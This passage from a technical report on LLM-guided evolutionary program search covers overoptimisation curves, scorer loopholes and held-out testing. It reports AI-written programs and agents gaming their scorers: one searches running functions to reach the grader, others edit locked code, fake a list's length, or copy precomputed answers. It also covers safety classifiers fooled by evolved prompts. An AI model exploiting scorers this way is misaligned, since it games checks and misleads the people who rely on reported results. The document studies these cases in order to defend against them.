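Most of those mistakes will do no harm. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking, and that excellent behaviour with a low score is less of a concern because a search is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more useful definition here, which counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy has made it worse, by the true goal, than the policy it started from. In a program search, this means comparing the winner with the seed on everything the user values. A speed of 9 in the example above would count as reward hacking.

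### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how a true objective changes as a proxy for it is optimized harder. They studied *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model's scores as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then used the smaller ones to select better answers or to train a language model to produce them.

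The simplest method was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence, between the original answers and the selected ones. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. It rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores.

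Best-of-n moves along this curve very slowly. If the true score peaked at about 150 samples, losing everything gained would take about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. Penalizing movement away from the original model, a common safeguard, had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Later work has extended the result more than it has overturned it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. With M comparisons and an optimisation budget K (the limit on the KL divergence), they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

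√(min(log M, K)).

Raising the budget far above log M therefore doesn't help and may do harm. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the gain. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain supported by 1,000 comparisons would require 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

None of these numbers apply directly to a program scorer, whose errors come from missing test cases and bugs. But Hu and Tang's results show a similar dependence on data. The scores in their loops overstated progress far less with 256 test items than with 16, so more search is safer when each score is based on more evidence.

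### How evolution builds on an error

In best-of-n, unlike in evolution, one candidate's high score does not influence the next candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this difference only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for program search.

Suppose exploiting a loophole in the scorer takes two unusual edits, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a proposal. Independent sampling would need about a million candidates to get both in one program. If the first edit raises the score on its own, an evolutionary search can find it after about 1,000 proposals, make that program a parent, and find the second after about 1,000 more. Evolution also finds genuine two-step improvements faster for the same reason.

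If a program scores highly because of a fault in the scorer, FunSearch's resets can also spread the error by copying that program to another island.

Random luck is a little different because a new program doesn't inherit its parent's lucky timing, but the database may keep the parent's inflated score and go on selecting it. New programs then have to beat a score that the parent might not reach again. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. In their loops, after 11 to 20 rounds, the current instruction's score was too high by about 14 points with 16 test items and about 2 points with 256. Their data are consistent with lock-in, but they didn't isolate its effect. Drawing new items each round didn't improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

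Building on earlier winners can accumulate real improvements as well as errors. Reinforcement learning also builds on its previous step, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it eventually reached a higher true score than best-of-n. The user therefore has to check whether a chain of edits is accumulating improvements or errors.

### When the scorer is exact

A mathematician could object that none of this applies to many of the method's best results. If the repaired circle-packing scorer accepts a packing with a larger sum of radii, that packing is better, however many candidates were tried before it. The score has no error to select for, so more search can't reduce the true value of the result.

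This reply is right when the score is the goal, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. *ExpEvolve* (2026) distinguishes deterministic scorers, which always give a program the same score, from noisy ones. A deterministic scorer can still measure the wrong thing. In the miniature, the twelve-item packing list gave exactly repeatable scores, but the rule selected with it did worse on other deliveries.

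It also matters whether the user wants the object or the program that made it. FunSearch's cap set of 512 lists is valid even if the program behind it fails in every other dimension, but a bin-packing rule has to work on lists of items the scorer never tested it on. An exact score for one output covers only a sample of the program's behaviour, and *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) notes that scores in FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are empirical and don't establish formal properties of the surviving code.

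### When to stop

Before a search, the user can score the seed about 20 times to estimate the random error. If the search will test 1,000 candidates, a final improvement of less than about three standard deviations could easily be luck. A deterministic scorer will return the same number every time, so the user should instead score the seed on several different sets of test cases.

During the search, the most useful check is to compare the seed and the current best program on cases that never influence selection. If the score keeps rising but the gain over the seed on these cases has stopped growing over several checks, it's time to stop the search or repair the scorer. Hu and Tang tried one such check, with 64 items after 19 rounds. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and used about a tenth of the resources needed to score the candidates. Individual estimates were still off by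 about 6 points, so one bad check isn't enough reason to end a run. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

There is little evidence that demanding stronger proof of improvement before every replacement helps. Hu and Tang tested several stricter acceptance rules, and none reliably beat keeping the higher-scoring program over a complete run. Strict rules also reject real improvements. It is less clear whether to add test cases or search more. On the question-sorting task, a prompt optimiser called MIPROv2 gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 test items and 5.8 with 16. Another optimiser, GEPA, gained about 19 with either number, perhaps because the smaller test set let it try many more prompts.

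The user should pause the search when the score jumps suddenly, especially if the jump is far larger than earlier improvements. The jump may be a breakthrough, but a rare, large scoring error would look the same, and reading one program takes little work compared with running a search on its descendants. If the program did exploit a fault, the user should fix the scorer and rescore the whole database before continuing. Otherwise, the search will keep selecting the same family of programs based on their old scores.

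When the score omits something important, the user can also decide in advance how much improvement would be enough. If a service needs an answer within 50 milliseconds, there may be no benefit in going from 40 to 30, and the search might save those 10 milliseconds by making something unmeasured worse. An exact mathematical score doesn't need this kind of limit. The reason to stop is then the resources the search uses. Oved and colleagues point out that these include the energy for tens of thousands of model calls in a single run.

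## Finding and closing loopholes

Most documented loopholes in program search arose because the scorer lacked one particular check. Otherwise dissimilar projects lack the same few checks, so grouping the cases by missing check makes them easier to learn from.

### Outputs that skip the work

For *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, researchers evolved rules for discarding 88% of a language model's working memory. Two of the rules scored 95.6 on a test of finding information in long texts. The model scored 95.7 with its memory intact, and the best established rule scored 70.6. The researchers found this suspicious and looked at which tokens the two rules kept. They kept all of them, because of one small edit:

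```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # before: the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # after: every token
```

`argpartition` moves the positions of the k best tokens to the end of a list, and `[-k:]` takes the last k entries. Without `[-k:]`, the rule returns the whole list and so keeps every token. The scorer graded the model's answers but didn't count the tokens, so this rule was hard to beat. With the missing characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

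The repaired scorer accepts a list only if it has exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. It treats any other list as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. The researchers had to relax the exact count for rules that keep whole blocks of tokens, since even legitimate ones can't always match it.

Held-out cases would not have exposed this exploit, because a rule that keeps everything will work on any text. The rule scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, though the search had used only a fraction of it.

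Other candidates have skipped the work in similar ways. In the load-balancing task in *Let the Barbarians In*, one program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the language model's parts a weight of zero. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), some models being trained to write machine-learning programs instead shuffled the sample answer file that came with a task and submitted it. Both scorers needed a rule about what a complete answer contains.

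### Access to the scorer

In the CloudCast task, a program must plan the lowest-cost data transfers between cloud providers, and its score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Sakarvadia and colleagues noticed that legitimate programs levelled off at about 0.01, a cost of $99, while some others scored above 0.015, a cost below $66. They found the explanation by reading the code. One program, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the functions running at that moment for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use what it found to grade several plans itself and return the best.

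Whether this is cheating depends on the goal. Comparing plans in a simulator is reasonable if the simulator will also be available when the program is used. Sakarvadia and colleagues wanted an algorithm that worked from the data provided, so they discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This filter is crude because it would also discard a legitimate program that cut the cost by more than a third and would keep an exploit that scored 0.014. A better fix is to run each candidate program in a separate process that doesn't contain the scorer.

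Candidates can also change code that the user meant to lock. OpenEvolve, the open-source system behind the cache experiments, did not enforce the markers around the editable code. Its default prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applied the proposer's edits didn't check where an edit landed. In one long run, at iteration 1,264, the proposer removed `[-k:]` from a locked function. The resulting program scored 95.6 and became the best in the run. An honest program from iteration 1,073 had scored 90.7, but the search did not retain it, so the researchers also lost real progress because of the loophole. They propose about ten lines of code that reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt explaining the rule.

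### Types and measurements taken on trust

The AlphaEvolve candidate that redefined the length of a list exploited a weakness in many Python scorers. A program can define a new type that behaves like a list except for its length. The test `isinstance(answer, list)` accepts the new type, and `len(answer)` then returns whatever number the program specifies. The exploit shows up as a contradiction, such as a list with a reported length of 500 that runs out after 20 items.

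The stricter test `type(answer) is list` rejects the new type, but a genuine list could still contain numbers altered to give wrong results in comparisons. Both problems are removed if the candidate prints its answer as text, as in the repaired circle-packing scorer.

A scorer should also make its own measurements. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which candidates may change any part of the training code. During testing, the scorer substitutes its own training data, test data, text length and loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors), so a candidate can't improve its score by rewriting the loss function to make its errors look smaller.

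### Conditions tested only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks that a function is positive. Such checks can be badly wrong. For example, a scorer might test a function on the interval from 0 to 1 only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

A user can check for this exploit by retesting the winner on a finer grid. Random points also help, but they easily miss a narrow dip. If the function is negative on one ten-thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will all miss it about 90% of the time.

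A limit on the function's slope gives a guarantee. If the slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value there. The scorer should therefore require

f(x_i) > L·h/2 at every tested point x_i.

For the cosine, L is about 628 and h is 0.01, so the function would have to exceed 3.14 at each point, and the scorer rejects it. The user has to restrict candidates to functions whose L the scorer can calculate. For a polynomial on this interval, a safe value for L is the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times its power.

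### Scorers that are themselves models

A scorer that contains a trained model is harder to repair, because its errors have no single cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Samvelyan and colleagues used evolutionary search to find prompts that made a language model give unsafe answers. A second model estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search produced prompts so unlike normal text that the second model classified safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favoured those prompts.

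The team replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues similarly list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. Neither team claims to have fully fixed the problem.

### Reviewing the set-up before the run

The best time to find a loophole is before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built includes a *critique agent*, a language model that scans the set-up for patterns that led to exploits in earlier experiments. They report that it was good at spotting common ones. But exploits still often appeared during the runs, and one mathematician said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for many of their tools is limited, and they don't report how many flaws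 the agent caught or missed. Because the agent looks for known patterns, it will presumably help least with new ones.

A user can also run a few useless programs through the scorer, such as ones that return nothing, their whole input, or the same constant every time. A program that kept the whole cache would have exposed the missing length check in minutes.

Google Cloud warns that if the scorer adds up several measures, the search may raise one and ignore the rest. It advises customers to work out the scores of a few imagined outcomes beforehand, and to expect two or three trial runs before the weights are right. If one measure still dominates, it suggests reducing that measure's weight.

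### Isolation and output rules

The next defence is to prevent the search from changing anything that determines the score. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the code that surrounds an AI agent. The improving model may read past runs, expected answers and scores to diagnose failures. It can write only to the agent's code and its own workspace, so it cannot change the scorers, the code that combines their results or the count of rounds.

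Isolation is harder when a task requires web access, because a model can search for the benchmark's answers. Some tasks in *Evo-Bench* consist of searching, so it kept web access and added a safeguard against looking up answers. It then added another control to stop models from getting around the safeguard.

Limiting the size of edits seems to help too. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that proposers exploited scorers significantly more often, and more subtly, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could only make limited edits. It recommends limited edits where possible. If a task needs complete rewrites, the user should first remove any code that the search has no reason to change.

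Google Cloud recommends five general techniques for preventing reward hacking. It doesn't publish error rates for them, but their weaknesses are fairly easy to see.

| Technique | What it can catch | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses certain Python features, such as `sys`, `inspect` or `eval` | Attempts to reach the scorer or the rest of the machine | Misses exploits written in ordinary code |
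| Compare the locked code with the original | Edits outside the markers | Misses exploits inside the markers |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Scores that depend on luck | Also rejects an honest random search, unless it fixes its random seed |
| Check for runs that finish in microseconds | Hard-coded answers | An honest short formula can be just as fast |
| Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see | Exploits based on reading the scorer | A program may still find the scorer while running |

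The CloudCast program is an example of the last problem, because it looked for the scoring functions at run time. The first technique might have stopped it, since `inspect` and `sys` are Python's usual tools for examining running functions. But only a rule about the output itself would have caught the first cache exploit. None of the five techniques would have stopped it, because it used ordinary code inside the editable block, gave the same output every time, and took as long to test as any other candidate.

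A mathematical limit on the score is another useful output rule. If 26 circles fit in a square of side 1 without overlapping, their total area is at most 1. The sum of their radii therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, and the scorer can reject any higher result without checking the packing. Unlike the cut-off for CloudCast, this limit can't reject a real breakthrough.

### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

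Some exploits will pass every automatic check, so the next step is to read the code before the search builds on it. Vesper, a search system from the Japanese technology company NEC, does this with a second AI agent. Once a candidate has a score, the agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. The search can't use flagged candidates as parents for new programs.

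*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested Vesper on packing 26 circles. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the detector flagged 7.8% of them in one configuration and 16.6% in another. It flagged none of the programs written by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These figures come from one task, with two runs per configuration.

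Without the detector, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded 10 billion. After Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3, the best result in both configurations was 2.63599. With the detector, the best results were 2.63599 in one configuration and 2.63110 in the other. These scores don't support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's results. The detector also used part of the token budget, so runs with it produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

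Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many honest programs the detector flagged or how many exploits it missed. The detector may have missed an important exploit. Vesper's winning sum of 2.63599 is higher than the record of 2.635983 that Packomania listed two months later. Vesper may have found a better packing that nobody registered, but it seems more likely that its winner exploited a rounding tolerance in the scorer.

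A detector has to be extremely reliable, because a single missed exploit can win the search. Suppose a run produces 26 exploits, the average in the first configuration, and the detector catches each one independently with 90% probability. At least one exploit will get through in 94% of runs. If the detector catches each with 99% probability, at least one will still get through in 23% of runs.

*Frontis-MA1* inspects programs earlier, before they run. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3-mini reads each program, and any program it flags receives a reward of −0.5 without being run. This saves computing time, but o3-mini has to judge the program without its output or score, and a suspicious score is often the best clue of a loophole.

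Reading every program takes a lot of work, so it helps to start with the most suspicious ones. These include programs whose score jumps suddenly, matches what a useless program would get, or is perfect. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for agent code that writes secure programs. The search reached 100 on every measure over 30 tasks, up from a combined score of 46.7 for the starting version, but the perfect result turned out to be an artifact. In other runs, candidates hard-coded the kinds of crash that occurred in the search tasks. Their scores on those tasks were genuine, but the candidates could not work anywhere else.

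### Repairing the scorer and starting again

The short trial runs that Bäuerle and colleagues describe save time on repairs, because a user who finds an exploit early can restart before spending days on a full search.

A repair should make the scorer reject the result it wrongly accepted, not only block the code that produced it. In the cache experiments, one route through editable code and another through locked code led to the same exploit. Enforcing the markers would have closed only the route through locked code, while a length check closes both.

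After repairing the scorer, the user should rescore the exploiting programs to confirm that the new check works. Correcting the fault in a program and scoring it again also shows how much of its original score was real. For the two cache rules, the faults had inflated the scores by about 27 and 69 points. It also makes sense to keep each exploit as a permanent test of the scorer, to catch any later revision that reopens the loophole.

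Starting a new run is usually safer than continuing with the old database. Even if the programs that used the exploit are gone, their influence may survive in their descendants or in notes the system wrote about why they scored well. To keep legitimate progress, a user can seed the new run with the best program from before the exploit appeared.

### How much hardening helps

Thaman (2026) measured the combined effect of several such defences in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark tests tool-using agents on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, and does not involve evolutionary selection among thousands of candidates. In the ordinary version, the grader's material is stored near the agent's input files. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers there and copied them.

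In the hardened version, Thaman restricted file access, protected the grader's files, rejected malformed output, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. The success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after, so hardening didn't seem to interfere with legitimate work. Protecting the grader and rejecting malformed output reduced exploits by 41.5% without the other measures, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

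These rates depend on a classifier that applied fixed rules to a log of everything the agent did. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, undetected exploits would be almost as common in the ordinary version as detected ones. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

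A drop of this size would help less in an evolutionary search, which gives the remaining exploits many more chances to appear. If 0.8% of 10,000 candidates exploited the scorer, selection would favour any of those 80 that scored higher than the legitimate programs. Hardening is still worthwhile, since it removes whole categories of exploit with little effort.

### Ordinary bugs or an endless supply

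Some users regard loopholes as ordinary bugs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* argues that once the checker is correct, candidates may use anything from hard-coded patterns to random search. The documented cases give this view some support, since several of the repairs are only a few lines long and a correct repair stops the particular exploit it targets.

The opposing view is that better proposers will keep finding new loopholes. Vesper's results suggest this, since only the stronger model produced programs that the detector flagged. The cheaper model's highest scores without the detector were also plausible, so a lenient detector probably isn't the only reason none of its programs were flagged. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be motivated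 mainly by interest in how a scorer worked.

However, capability alone doesn't explain which models exploit scorers. In Thaman's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks with no detected exploits, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited the set-up in 11.8% of runs. *Frontis-MA1* reports exploits particularly in its smaller models, on tasks that were too hard for them. The cache researchers recommend stronger reasoning models as more likely to follow a rule that the software doesn't enforce, though they didn't test this.

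Difficulty seems to matter more consistently. Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and all 13 models used those exploits more often. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. For the models that started near zero, the individual increases were too small to be statistically significant, but the overall pattern was clear. This is a concern for program search because people use it on problems where honest improvements are rare and become rarer as a run goes on.

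The bug view is right when the user can write down everything that makes an answer valid. A valid circle packing has the right number of circles, all inside the walls and none overlapping, so a checker that tests these conditions exactly leaves nothing to exploit. No such complete list exists for a cache rule or a load balancer, and the problem is worse when the scorer relies on a trained model. In these cases, each repair removes one loophole without showing how many remain, and Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve. Users of such scorers should read the top programs from every run, including runs after the latest repair.

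## Checking that a high score holds elsewhere

A candidate can work only on the cases the scorer ran, even if it exploits no loophole. The round 3 rule in the bin-packing miniature had this problem, which the user could discover only by trying lists with smaller items.

### Three sets of cases

The usual protection is to divide the available cases into three sets before the search starts. The scorer runs candidates on the first set, and the results determine which ones become parents. When the search ends, the user runs the best ten or twenty candidates on the second set and picks the winner. The user leaves the third set untouched until that choice is final, then runs the winner on it and reports that score.

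The second set is needed because the top search scores are partly luck. Picking the best of twenty candidates on the second set also favours a lucky one, so the winner's score there is still a little too high. The third set gives a fair estimate as long as it influences no decision. If a user dislikes the result and goes back to improve the program, the third set has become another selection set, and the next report needs new cases.

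How the user divides the cases also matters. Suppose a company has 100 days of records from its data centre. If it picks 20 at random for the final test, most will fall next to days the search has used, and neighbouring days tend to be alike. The last 20 days make a better test, because the program will have to work on days that come after the search.

The language model may also have seen the answer in training. *Barbarians at the Gate* describes a search for a good order in which to run database transactions. The search started from random orders and arrived at the best published method, which the researchers thought the model had probably learned in training. The model may also have seen test cases from public benchmarks, so cases written after the model was trained are safer.

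Held-out cases from the same source as the search cases show whether a program works on new cases from that source, but not how it performs when the source changes.

### Packing rules on unfamiliar lists

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested evolved bin-packing rules on many new kinds of list, using 6,064 lists from 12 public collections. They compared three rules from FunSearch and two from the EoH project with five human-designed rules, including best fit. Most of these collections were made for packers that see all the items in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items to suit rules that see one at a time.

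Best fit had the lowest average excess and came first, alone or tied, on 10 of the 12 collections. A FunSearch rule evolved on items with evenly spread sizes came second overall. The FunSearch rule evolved on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve, came last on every collection. It had done very well on its own kind of list:

| Test lists | Excess bins, best fit | Excess bins, FunSearch's Weibull rule |
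|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Training distribution, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Training distribution, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| Public collections, average | 5.85% | 113.21% |

An ordinary held-out test would have produced only the first three rows. Those rows are the relevant ones for a company whose deliveries follow that distribution, so it should use the evolved rule. If a company doesn't know what its deliveries will look like, it should use best fit, since the evolved rule could more than double the number of bins.

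Sim and colleagues also used an evolutionary search, without a language model, to create test lists. The search arranged items of sizes 20 to 100 until one chosen rule beat all the others, and it found 100 such lists for nine of the ten rules. One FunSearch rule that had ranked low on the public collections came within 1% of the best result on 28% of the lists that favoured other rules, more often than any other rule did. It had evolved on items in the same size range, so it seems to work on new lists as long as the sizes stay in that range. A user could apply this method to search for cases in which the seed program beats the winner.

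### Why the evolved rules fail

In a follow-up, *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, final version June 2026), Herrmann and Pallez worked out what the rules do. The FunSearch rule for evenly spread item sizes is a list of conditions on the gap that an item would leave in a bin of capacity 150. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, the rule puts it there. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin where the gap would be more than 21, opening a new bin if necessary. The rule never leaves a gap between those limits, and about half of its conditions don't affect the packing.

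This suits the training lists, where no item was smaller than 20, so such gaps were nearly always wasted. But if 120 items of size 10 arrive, the rule stops filling each bin at 12 items, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20. It uses 10 bins, while best fit puts 15 items in each bin and uses 8.

The rule also needs many items, because it leaves space in bins for later items to fill. Herrmann and Pallez found that it did worse than best fit on lists of fewer than 90 items, even when the item sizes came from the training distribution.

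The Weibull rule relies on the same idea, though this is hard to see in its code. One line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare the rule's choices with those of a simpler rule, item by item, to find that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20. That number appears nowhere in the code. Only about 8% of items in the rule's training distribution are smaller than 20, so it rarely lost anything by ignoring such gaps. Someone who reads a program may therefore find a loophole without learning when the program will fail.

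Herrmann and Pallez then turned the idea into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. An item goes into the fullest bin if that would leave a gap of at most a. Otherwise it goes into a bin where the gap would be at least about b, or into a new bin. With a = 1 and b = 21, a version of this rule used 0.12% fewer bins than FunSearch's Weibull rule on the Weibull distribution. After choosing new values for each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop, they found that the simple rules matched or beat all the evolved rules on every distribution they tried.

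Sim and colleagues adjusted the constants in the evolved rules, gained almost nothing, and suggested that no amount of tuning would help. Their result seems to conflict with Herrmann and Pallez's, but the two groups tuned for different lists. Sim and colleagues tuned each rule on lists from its original distribution, where it was already good, while Herrmann and Pallez tuned theirs for the lists on which they would use it. The general idea transfers to other lists if they are long and have few small items, but the specific constants found by evolution do not.

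Herrmann and Pallez concede that it may have helped to know that a rule better than best fit existed. FunSearch deserves some credit for showing this, which was the main use of its program here. People then wrote a rule that was easier to understand and adapt than FunSearch's.

### AlphaEvolve's probe for Gemini

In the bin-packing studies, other researchers changed the test cases after the search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind planned for different test cases from the beginning. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using *activation probes*, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state as the model processes a prompt. Running a probe takes far less computation than having a second language model read every prompt.

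The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts and were deliberately different in kind. For example, the ordinary, harmless prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none of those in the validation set were. The test set also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, although the probes were trained only on short ones.

AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which gives each token in the prompt a weight and averages the results. It generated about 2,500 designs and graded each by a weighted average of its errors on validation data. This score left out attacks disguised by *jailbreaks* (wording designed to get past safeguards) and false alarms on long prompts.

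Validation error fell during the search, but test error fell less. Kramár and colleagues attribute the early drop in validation error largely to noise. Training the same design from different random starting values gives probes of different quality, so the search could lower validation error by selecting designs that happened to get good starting values. They reduced the noise by training each design several times. The validation and test prompts also differed deliberately, which may explain part of the gap.

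The overall test error still fell by more than a quarter, but not every kind of error improved:

| Test result | Seed probe | AlphaEvolve's final probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| False alarms on long, harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
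| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |

The new probe missed nearly five times as many known jailbreaks, and its false alarms on long prompts rose from almost none. The score included neither of these errors. It also left out attacks rewritten as stories, which the probe became better at detecting, so an unscored quality doesn't always suffer. But a user who saw only the overall error would not know that the probe had become worse at anything.

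The researchers had also designed probes by hand. The one they selected had a test error of 2.64% and performed about as well as AlphaEvolve's probe. When they resampled their results to compare the two, each did better about half the time.

Late in the run, the programs' comments described strange ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", and the final design contained complicated gating. Kramár and colleagues suspect this came from one of their own prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. An earlier, much simpler design already had the main improvement. It took each detector's highest score in the prompt instead of an average, so that a long harmless passage couldn't dilute a short attack, and its test error was 2.87%. The later additions may have helped a little, but the simpler program would be easier to check and maintain.

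They recommend this kind of search for safety research whose goal can be written as one number or a small set of numbers. They advise starting with a short run, looking at measures that the search isn't optimising, and finding out why those lag behind the score before starting a longer run. Because these extra measures influence the next design, they serve the same purpose as the second set of cases above, and the final report still needs results on prompts that nobody has consulted. They also warn that building a sound test takes a lot of work. In a separate experiment, an early run also exploited the scorer by crashing the servers that were supposed to answer.

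Before committing to more precise measurements, Kramár and colleagues simulated the search. They treated each new program as a random improvement over the seed plus a random measurement error. This shows roughly how much of an apparent gain could come from noise, and it takes much less computing than a real run.

### A cloud-scheduling policy

Researchers in computer systems test many of their ideas in simulators, so they already have scorers. A case study in *Barbarians at the Gate* looked at spot machines, which cloud companies rent out at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take back at any time. A job has to finish by its deadline, and every change of machine adds set-up time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule. If the job is behind, the policy uses any available spot machine, even one the company will soon take back.

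OpenEvolve produced a replacement in five hours for less than $20. Its policy tracks how stable spot machines have been lately and skips unreliable ones while there is time to spare. Average savings were 7% higher than with Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% higher on individual records of machine availability. The policy met every deadline in the simulator.

The search used 30% of the availability records, but the 7% gain is an average over all of them, including that 30%. If the gain was 10% on the records used in the search, it would be 5.7% on the rest. The researchers also ran an experiment that kept 70% of the records for testing. They report that searching on a single pattern of availability produced worse results on other workloads.

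*Let the Barbarians In* later repeated the search three times with each of several systems, using 100 iterations per run instead of 400. Uniform Progress, the human design, had a cost of 101.7 on this test. With GPT-5 as the proposer, only GEPA's policies had a lower average cost, at 99.1. ShinkaEvolve's averaged 107.2 and OpenEvolve's 112.7. OpenEvolve may have done worse than before because the runs were shorter. In a version of the task with several cloud regions, all three systems averaged 12% to 14% below the human baseline. Repeated runs are useful for deciding whether to pay for a search, but someone who already has a program needs test results for that program.

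Holding back cases can't reveal a mistake in the simulator, because all three sets run in the same one. *Barbarians at the Gate* therefore recommends moving from rough cost models to more detailed simulators and finally to the real system. This is practical if only a few candidates reach the last stage.

It also describes problems for which the method is a poor choice:

- Some improvements need coordinated changes in many parts of a system, as in the protocols that keep several servers in agreement. Current models are more reliable when they edit a small, separate piece of code.
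- Some results are hard to verify. A user can easily check that a load balancer has assigned every task, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary database query plans always return the same answer.
- Some tests take too long or cost too much. A search that needs hundreds of evaluations could take months if each one lasted many hours.
- Some problems already have exact solvers, such as those for integer linear programming, and then there is little reason to evolve a heuristic.

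### From a pattern to a proof

For some mathematical programs, a proof can cover every case. The best example is the small three-dimensional Kakeya set that AlphaEvolve found for Georgiev and colleagues. It contains a line in every direction, and its points are triples of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p.

The scorer ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets the program built, after adjusting for the size of each space. This favoured programs that worked for many primes.

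To cover the primes the scorer hadn't tested, Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think. It derived the formula for the size of the set, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, along with a proof. They compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. The reader can check this by hand for p = 5, where the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53 of the 125 points in the space. The construction has five layers, one for each value of the first coordinate. Four layers contain 9 points each and the other contains 17, which also makes 53.

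A wrong formula is unlikely to match several primes exactly, but the written proof could still contain a gap. AlphaProof therefore translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This confirmed the result for the infinitely many primes it covers, not just those the scorer tested.

The proof doesn't show that the set is the smallest possible. For p = 5, a known lower bound is 39 points, so the minimum could be anywhere from 39 to 53. Lean also can't check whether the formal definition of a Kakeya set is the one mathematicians intend. If the definition left out some directions, Lean could accept a correct proof of an easier statement. People have to read the definition and judge whether the result is new and interesting.

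The full chain worked because the proof used fairly elementary steps that Lean's mathematical library already contained. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof couldn't handle. The formula also had an error term instead of an exact value, so Georgiev and colleagues couldn't compare it with their recorded sizes. They checked the proof by hand.

A packing rule or a probe can't have the same guarantee, because nobody can specify exactly which deliveries or prompts will arrive next year. A proof could still show something narrower, such as that a packing rule never overfills a bin.

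### A checklist for an evolved program

Someone who receives an evolved program can work through these steps before relying on it:

1. Get the scorer and the cases that it ran, and ask how many candidates the search tried.
2. Find out which cases picked the winner and which produced the reported result. If any case did both, measure the program again on new ones.
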